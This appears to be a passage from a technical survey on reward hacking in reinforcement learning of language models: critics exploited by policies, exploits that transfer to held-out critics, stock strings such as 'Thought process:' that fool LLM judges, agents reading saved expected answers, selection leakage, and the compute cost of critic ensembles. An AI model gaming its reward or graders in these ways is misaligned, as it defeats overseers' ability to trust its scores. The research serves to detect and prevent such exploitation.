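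Imitating the gold critic's reasoning seems to have made the training critics deceivable in the same way. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning critics by reinforcement learning alone, the policies still exploited the training critic but no longer fooled the gold critic. At 4 billion parameters, the two kinds of critic agreed with the gold critic almost equally well, scoring 85.9 with imitation and 85.1 without it, where 100 is perfect agreement. Agreement on ordinary responses therefore did not show whether an exploit of one critic would work on the other. A held-out critic is a poor test if the developer used its outputs to train the critic that supplies the reward.

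Liu and colleagues tested only one other critic, GPT-4.1, which comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, so the result does not show that the deception works across developers. Policies based on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did worse on the benchmark. The task also matters, because a refusal would fail a final-answer check in mathematics, but a critic grading a proof has no such protection.

Some exploits work on many critics in reasoning tasks, including the single symbols and stock opening phrases mentioned earlier. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that such answers often earned rewards on five reasoning benchmarks. Other exploits transfer poorly. Some of the critics Lyu and colleagues used for training accepted certain exploits up to 90% of the time, but a 27-billion-parameter Qwen critic accepted "Thought process:" on only 1.5% of 471 problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none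 of the other strings they tested. They did not train a policy against the Qwen critic because it accepted too few exploits for the planned experiment. A policy trained against it might still have found other exploits that worked on it.

Before training, a developer can run a similar test by giving the held-out critic known exploits of the training critic. During training, someone should also read a sample of the outputs, especially after a sudden rise in the held-out score. Reading a handful of outputs would have been enough in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

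### How selection leaks information

The third way to lose independence doesn't require a deceptive policy. Suppose a developer scores 20 equally good checkpoints with a held-out critic, each score has an independent random error of one percentage point, and the developer keeps the highest. The winner's score will be about 1.9 points too high on average, since that is the expected maximum of 20 standard normal errors. (The bound on best-of-K selection would allow up to 2.4 points.)

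With the 2.9-point standard error calculated earlier for 300 problems, the inflation would be 5.4 points. Using the same problems for every checkpoint correlates the checkpoints' errors, which reduces the inflation. It would be 3.8 points at a correlation of 0.5.

Scoring the winner again on new problems removes this inflation but not the critic's own bias. Suppose one checkpoint solves 80% of problems and the critic accepts 80% of its solutions. Another solves only 75%, but the critic accepts 83% of its solutions, including some wrong ones. The second checkpoint will tend to win on any new set of problems. Selection can therefore overfit to the problems, the critic, or both.

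Besides choosing a checkpoint, a developer might use held-out scores to set the KL penalty, choose a rule for combining critics or decide when to stop, and each of these decisions leaks information. The leak is largest when the developer retrains the training critic on solutions that the held-out critic rejected, as the previous section suggested. Suppose the policy uses two exploits equally often, and the held-out critic always catches one and always misses the other. The training critic learns from the labels to reject the first exploit, so the policy abandons it and keeps the second. The held-out critic then goes from catching half of the exploits to catching none. Retraining is still worthwhile, but afterward a small gap between the two critics' scores is weaker evidence that the policy isn't exploiting a blind spot.

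Developers can also overfit the critic while preparing it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a critic prompt that its developers tuned on 15 code directories until its verdicts matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched them only 51.9% of the time. If the first 15 were among the 54, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. The paper also reports a more direct leak, in which agents with file access found saved results from earlier evaluations and read the expected answers.

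### The reusable holdout

Statisticians have the same problem when they test many hypotheses on one set of reserved data, and Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a solution in *The Reusable Holdout*. To demonstrate the problem, they generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random attributes each, labeled the records at random, and split them equally into a training set and a holdout set. They then built a classifier from 500 attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets. Its measured accuracy was above 63% on both sets, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. It scored well on the holdout set because it combined 500 attributes that each happened to correlate slightly with the labels there.

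Their method, Thresholdout, never lets the analyst see the holdout set directly. For each quantity the analyst asks about, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It computes the quantity's average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the training average.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with random noise added.

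As long as the training and holdout sets give similar answers, the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout set. If the holdout set is large enough, all the answers are close to the true averages with high probability, even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. This guarantee holds until the total number of questions is exponential in the size of the holdout set, or the number of questions on which the two sets disagree is quadratic in it. In the experiment on noise, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

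A developer could apply Thresholdout to critics by splitting the evaluation problems into an open set and a sealed set, then measuring the share of a checkpoint's solutions that the held-out critic accepts on each. If the two rates are similar, the developer sees only the rate on the open set. Thresholdout guarantees that the reported rate is close to the critic's acceptance rate on all problems of that kind, but not that the accepted solutions are correct. A checkpoint can therefore still overfit to the critic, even though the method prevents overfitting to the problems.

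The companion paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), includes a simpler approach based on counting the possible answers. After k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories, so the developer can have arrived at no more than 2ᵏ next questions. The chance of a misleading result on the next question is therefore at most 2ᵏ times the chance for a single question fixed in advance, whatever the earlier answers were.

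With 2,000 sealed problems, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that the measured acceptance rate is more than 5 points too high at no more than exp(−2 × 2,000 × 0.05²), or about 0.0045%. After ten yes-or-no answers, the bound is still under 5%. It grows much more slowly if a developer monitoring a training run asks only whether the rate has fallen below a fixed threshold, and stops at the first yes. Every earlier answer must then have been no, so there is only one possible history before each question, and a hundred evaluations have at most a 0.5% chance in total of a misleading result. With only 300 problems, the bound is 22% for a single question, which is too weak to be useful.

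### Comparing the remedies

The remedies for these three failures have different strengths:

| Remedy | Shared blind spots | Deception that carries over | Selection | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | Catches errors that change the answer | Unaffected by persuasive wording | Can still overfit to the problems | Needs known answers and misses faulty steps |
| Expert grading | Catches errors that experts recognize | Usually catches it | Works if the solutions are new each time | Small samples |
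| Fresh problems | No help | No help | Prevents overfitting to the problems, but not to the critic | Supply of similar problems |
| Second, sealed critic | Helps if its errors differ | Helps if the deception doesn't work on it | Works until the developer acts on its scores | Loses its independence with use |
| Limit on queries | No help | No help | Slows the leak | Less detailed monitoring |

An exact checker is the best reference where one exists, but it also has to distinguish between solutions. In Afrin and Shihab's test on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, none of the solutions passed, so the checker gave no information about which were better.

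Experts can detect a common exploit with little work. If 30% of the solutions that the held-out critic accepts are wrong, a random sample of nine has a 96% chance of including at least one wrong solution. For a 95% chance, experts need to check 59 solutions if 5% are wrong, and about 300 if 1% are wrong. These numbers assume that the experts recognize the error, which is harder in a long proof than in a refusal to write an essay.

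Measuring accuracy precisely takes more grading, and a critic may not reduce the amount much. Suppose a critic accepts 93% of 2,000 solutions, and experts grade a random 100 of them. They reject 15 that the critic accepted and accept 2 that it rejected. Subtracting the difference of 13 points from the critic's rate gives an estimated accuracy of 80%. The standard error of this estimate is 3.95 points, compared with 4.0 points using the experts' grades alone. Afrin and Shihab cite a more general result by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), who found that scores from a critic no more capable than the model it evaluates can reduce the number of true labels needed only to a limited extent.

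The remedies work best in combination. A developer can use the ordinary held-out critic for frequent yes-or-no monitoring and have experts grade a few accepted solutions at each major decision. It can save fresh problems and a sealed critic from a different developer until it has chosen the final checkpoint. If the sealed critic rejects that checkpoint and training resumes to fix the problem, the next final test needs a new sealed critic.

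## What the defenses cost in compute

Each additional critic uses compute that a developer could instead use for longer training or a single, larger critic. A rough count of arithmetic operations is enough to compare these options.

Let N be the number of parameters in the policy, and suppose each critic is the same size. When a language model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so writing a token takes about 2N operations. A training update needs this forward pass and a backward pass that costs about twice as much, which makes 6N per token. A critic that only scores a solution needs 2N per token to read it, and a step-level critic can score every step in the same pass. With k critics, the cost per solution token is

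2N + 6N + 2kN = (8 + 2k)N.

If each critic also writes a critique as long as the solution, it needs another 2N per solution token. The ratio between five critics and one also depends on how large the critics are compared with the policy:

| Critics | One critic | Five critics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's size, score only | 10N | 18N | 1.8 |
| Policy's size, also write a critique | 12N | 28N | 2.3 |
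| A tenth of the policy's size, score only | 8.2N | 9N | 1.1 |
| Ten times the policy's size, score only | 28N | 108N | 3.9 |

Training with five critics never takes five times as much compute as training with one, because the policy's compute stays the same. The policy needs more compute when the algorithm uses each solution for several updates. Coste and colleagues set PPO to go over each batch four times, which would raise the compute for updates from 6N to 24N. With five critics of the policy's size, the total would then be 36N instead of 28N, or 1.3 times as much as with one.

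### Memory, time and critic training

The count does not include memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter critic take up 14 gigabytes, so five critics use 70 of the 80 gigabytes on an A100 processor, leaving little for processing solutions. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* left a full ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter critics out of its PPO experiments because PPO would have required loading all of them during training.

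Each operation takes longer when a model is writing than when it is scoring. A model writes one token at a time, and the processor has to load all the parameters from memory for each token, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. A critic can score all the tokens of a finished solution at once. If operations take five times as long during writing as during other work, five critics that only score take 1.4 times as long as one, while five that write critiques take 2.7 times as long. Running the critics in parallel on more processors saves time but doesn't reduce the computation.

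Training each critic also takes 6N of compute per token of training data. If each critic trains on a tenth as many tokens as the policy's run contains, the total is 10.6N per solution token with one critic and 21N with five. The ratio of five-critic to one-critic compute therefore rises from 1.8 to about 2 when critic training is included.

### Applying the count to each defense

Each additional critic in an ensemble adds 2N to the computation. Coste and colleagues found a noticeable improvement between three and four critics but little between four and five, so a developer who uses four instead of five saves 11% of the computation and loses little robustness.

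An ensemble adds relatively more compute in best-of-n sampling, because there are no policy updates. Going from one critic to five triples the operations per token, from 4N to 12N. But the number of samples can matter more than the number of critics. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on A100 processors to generate 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and score them with the proxy and gold reward models. With the model sizes in their main experiments, the five critics would account for under 3% of the operations and the gold model for over 80%. Compute also grows exponentially with the amount of optimization. One more nat of KL divergence takes about 2.7 times as many samples, which would bring the total to roughly 1,900 hours.

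Random rotation uses one critic per batch, so its compute is 10N however many critics the developer has. Its updates are noisier than an ensemble's, though, and it uses more total compute than a five-critic ensemble if it needs more than 1.8 times as many training steps. The developer can keep the inactive critics on disk when switching between batches. Drawing a critic for each problem instead reduces the noise but requires keeping all the critics in memory.

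Retraining can take more than twice the compute of an ensemble. Wolf and colleagues got their most reliable results by restarting the policy from its original checkpoint in each of four rounds. Four full runs against one critic take 40N of compute for every solution token in a single run, compared with 18N for one run against five critics. Pooling labels across rounds also increases the compute needed to train each new critic. Over four rounds, the critics train on 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 batches of labels, compared with 4 if each uses only the latest batch. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) point out in *WARM* that retraining creates a continuous need for human annotation as well as computation.

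Updating a critic on every batch avoids the restarts. Scoring with the critic takes 2N and training it takes 6N, which brings the total to 16N. A critic like PRIME's also needs a frozen reference model, which raises the total to 18N, the same as five fixed critics. Labels from repeated analysis take much more compute. If a model writes 64 analyses of a proof, each as long as the proof, labeling takes about 130N per token of the proof. Labeling only one proof in ten this way would add 13N and more than double the compute for training.

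A held-out critic adds little compute because it runs only at checkpoints. Suppose each training step uses 256 solutions and the developer evaluates the policy on 300 problems every 25 steps. Writing the evaluation solutions and scoring them with both critics adds about 3% to training compute. If the held-out critic is ten times the policy's size, the evaluations add 11%, while training with that critic would take 2.8 times as much compute as training with a critic of the policy's size. On a limited compute budget, a developer can therefore use a much stronger critic for monitoring than for training.

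### Cheaper ensembles

Several designs imitate an ensemble without the cost of separate critics. They rely on the way developers usually build a critic, which consists of a backbone, the large language model that turns a solution into a list of numerical features, and a head, a small layer that turns the features into a score. For five critics, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Critic parameters to store | Operations per solution token | Gives disagreement between members |
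|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate critics | 5N | 18N | Yes |
| One backbone, five heads | About N | About 10N | Yes |
| One backbone, five LoRA adapters | Slightly over N | About 18N | Yes |
| Averaged parameters (WARM) | N | 10N | No |
| Merged experts (UMM-RM) | N | 10N | No |

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, compared three critic heads on a shared backbone with three separate critics. The policy and the critics had 1.3 billion parameters, a 6.7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward, and both ensembles used the lowest of their three scores. During PPO on general instructions, both ensembles reached similar gold rewards, while a single critic led to overoptimization. To prevent overoptimization, the separate critics needed three passes each through the training data, or nine in total, while the shared model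 needed one.

The weakness of this design follows from its structure. Head i computes its score as

rᵢ = wᵢ · f(x),

where f(x) is the list of features and wᵢ is the head's own set of weights. If the backbone gives a faulty step the same features as a correct one, every head gives the two steps the same score, whatever its weights. The heads can disagree only about how to value what the backbone has detected. Ahmed and colleagues also cite earlier work on summarization in which disagreement between such heads was only weakly related to the model's actual error.

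Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds small trainable matrices to a model's layers, so each ensemble member can adjust the features slightly while sharing one stored copy of the backbone. Because each adapter changes the features, the backbone has to process the solution once per member. This design therefore saves memory and training compute but does not reduce the number of operations needed for scoring.

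*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* tested three-member ensembles of each kind. In best-of-n sampling, the LoRA ensemble and the separate critics did equally well, and both beat the shared backbone. In PPO, the LoRA ensemble did best of those that fit in memory, but its lead on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, was small (4.35 against 4.20 for the shared backbone, each plus or minus about 0.1). The adapters worked well only after the researchers had trained the whole backbone on part of the preference data, so the members share any errors the backbone learned at that stage. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment (2024)* describes other work that criticized ordinary LoRA ensembles for having members that were too similar and changed the training to make them differ.

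Ramé and colleagues trained several critics from the same pretrained model, varying the data order, learning rate, dropout and starting checkpoint, then averaged their parameters to make one critic. A developer still has to train every member, but the averaged critic takes no more compute to run than a single critic. Weight averaging works because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay close enough that the averaged model is at least as accurate as its members are on average. It fails for models trained separately from scratch.

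In experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, a policy trained on the averaged weights of six critics won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained on the best single critic. The judge was a larger model that had also labeled the critics' training data, so the result can't reveal errors in those labels. In an independent comparison, weight averaging did better than ordinary ensembles of two critics, the largest the researchers had the resources to test. Averaging ten critics instead of six delayed exploitation but didn't raise peak quality, and quality eventually fell in every case.

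Ramé and colleagues' theoretical explanation also shows why shared blind spots survive. Let p be the probability that a training run learns to rely on a feature. In a simplified model, averaging many critics' scores gives the feature a weight proportional to p, and averaging their parameters gives it a weight proportional to p². The weight of an accidental pattern that 20% of runs learn drops from 0.2 to 0.04, which is the intended benefit. But the weight of a useful sign of quality that half the runs learn also drops, from 0.5 to 0.25, while the weight of a preference for long answers that every run learns stays at 1. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that their method would probably reproduce such a preference. Averaging parameters also leaves a single critic, with no disagreement to penalize, so a developer can't combine it with the minimum or the uncertainty-weighted rule.

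**Merged experts.** Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, train the members inside one model. They copy feed-forward layers of a language model into eight "experts" each. One expert always runs, and for each token a router selects two, four or six of the other seven. After training on preferences, they average the experts back into an ordinary layer, with 75% of the weight on the expert that always runs. They measured the costs with a 1.1-billion-parameter model:

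| Critic | Training time | Time to score 32 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Single critic | About 1 hour | 382 ms |
| Experts before merging | About 1.5 hours | 914 ms |
| Four separate critics | About 4 hours | 1,544 ms |
| UMM-RM | About 2 hours | 382 ms |

The four separate critics took 4.04 times as long as one to score the responses, which is consistent with the operation count. For a whole training run with a policy the same size as one critic, the operation count with four critics is 1.6 times the count with one.

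In PPO, the versions trained with four or six selected experts generally reached higher gold rewards than ensembles of four separate critics and a weight average of three. The gold reward still declined after its peak. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data as the critics. Results were less favorable when GPT-4.1 nano compared the policies' responses. The six-expert version won 22% of comparisons against the mean of four critics, lost 18% and tied the rest, while the four-expert version lost more often than it won. The single critic was also a weak baseline, picking the preferred response only 44.6% of the time on one set of human comparisons about helpfulness, which is worse than chance. UMM-RM reached 57.6%, but it remains unclear how much the method would help a critic that was already accurate.

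None of the four lower-compute designs has been tested against a policy that learns to reason, and all of them require members with the same pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that the harm from shared pretraining varies. With 770-million-parameter critics and the weakest KL penalty, an ensemble that shared its pretraining achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that separately pretrained critics did. With 3-billion-parameter critics, it achieved practically all of that improvement.

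Most developers don't have the compute to pretrain each critic separately. Pretraining a critic on a trillion tokens takes 6N × 10¹² operations, 600 times as many as an entire policy run of a billion solution tokens with one critic. Developers can instead start each critic from a different published model, which requires no pretraining of their own, but they then have to store and run every critic separately.

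### Five critics or one larger critic

Five critics with N parameters each need about the same storage, fine-tuning compute and inference compute as one critic with 5N parameters. Coste and colleagues give the larger critic's need for a larger pretrained model as a reason to prefer ensembles, but this matters only if no suitable model is available.

Averaging five small critics whose errors have correlation ρ reduces the typical error to √((1 + 4ρ)/5) of a single small critic's. At a correlation of 0.65, that is a 15% reduction, so the larger critic is the better choice if its typical error is more than 15% smaller than a small critic's. At a correlation of 0.2, it would have to be more than 40% smaller. This comparison covers only ordinary errors, and the larger critic may or may not have a blind spot that all five small critics share.

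Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments allow a rough test on Reddit summaries, because each of their model sizes is about four times the one below it. The next table sets the T5-XXL scores given earlier for the weakest KL penalty side by side:

| Five small critics | Same pretraining | Separate pretraining | One larger critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters each | −1.31 | −0.82 | 1.43 (770 million) |
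| 770 million parameters each | 1.56 | 2.04 | 1.73 (3 billion) |

The larger critic did far better than five of the smallest ones, although the five took about 40% more compute to run. At the next size, five critics with the same pretraining did slightly worse than the larger critic, while five with separate pretraining did better, using about 30% more compute to run. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles improved results at every critic size they tried, so a developer with enough compute can benefit from both larger critics and ensembles.

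A larger critic is not always worth the extra compute. A reward model ten times larger made little difference to HERO's accuracy, but by the operation count, training Tao and colleagues' policy with it took 3.8 times as much compute. However, HERO confines the reward model's scores to a narrow range, so a better reward model has less room to help.

No published study seems to have compared many small critics with one large critic at equal compute on reasoning tasks. *Variation in Verification (2025)* comes closest. It compares one small critic, Qwen2.5-7B, with one large one, GPT-4o, for selecting solutions. On hard problems, GPT-4o was clearly better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the accuracy of the selected solutions improved substantially. On the hardest problems, it was only slightly better, so the small critic was the more efficient choice. The paper recommends measuring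 both critics on a validation set and using the large one only if the gap is wide. That test is sensible for selection but of little use for training, where a critic's accuracy on ordinary solutions has been a poor guide to how easily a policy can exploit it.

A developer can also spend compute on improving the critic already in use. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review (2026)* describes a method that proposes possible errors in a solution and then checks each one. After training, the method needed just over a quarter of the compute to reject the same share of wrong solutions, 58%. Repeating each check up to 30 times helps less, because in theory it only gives a more precise estimate of the checking model's judgment.
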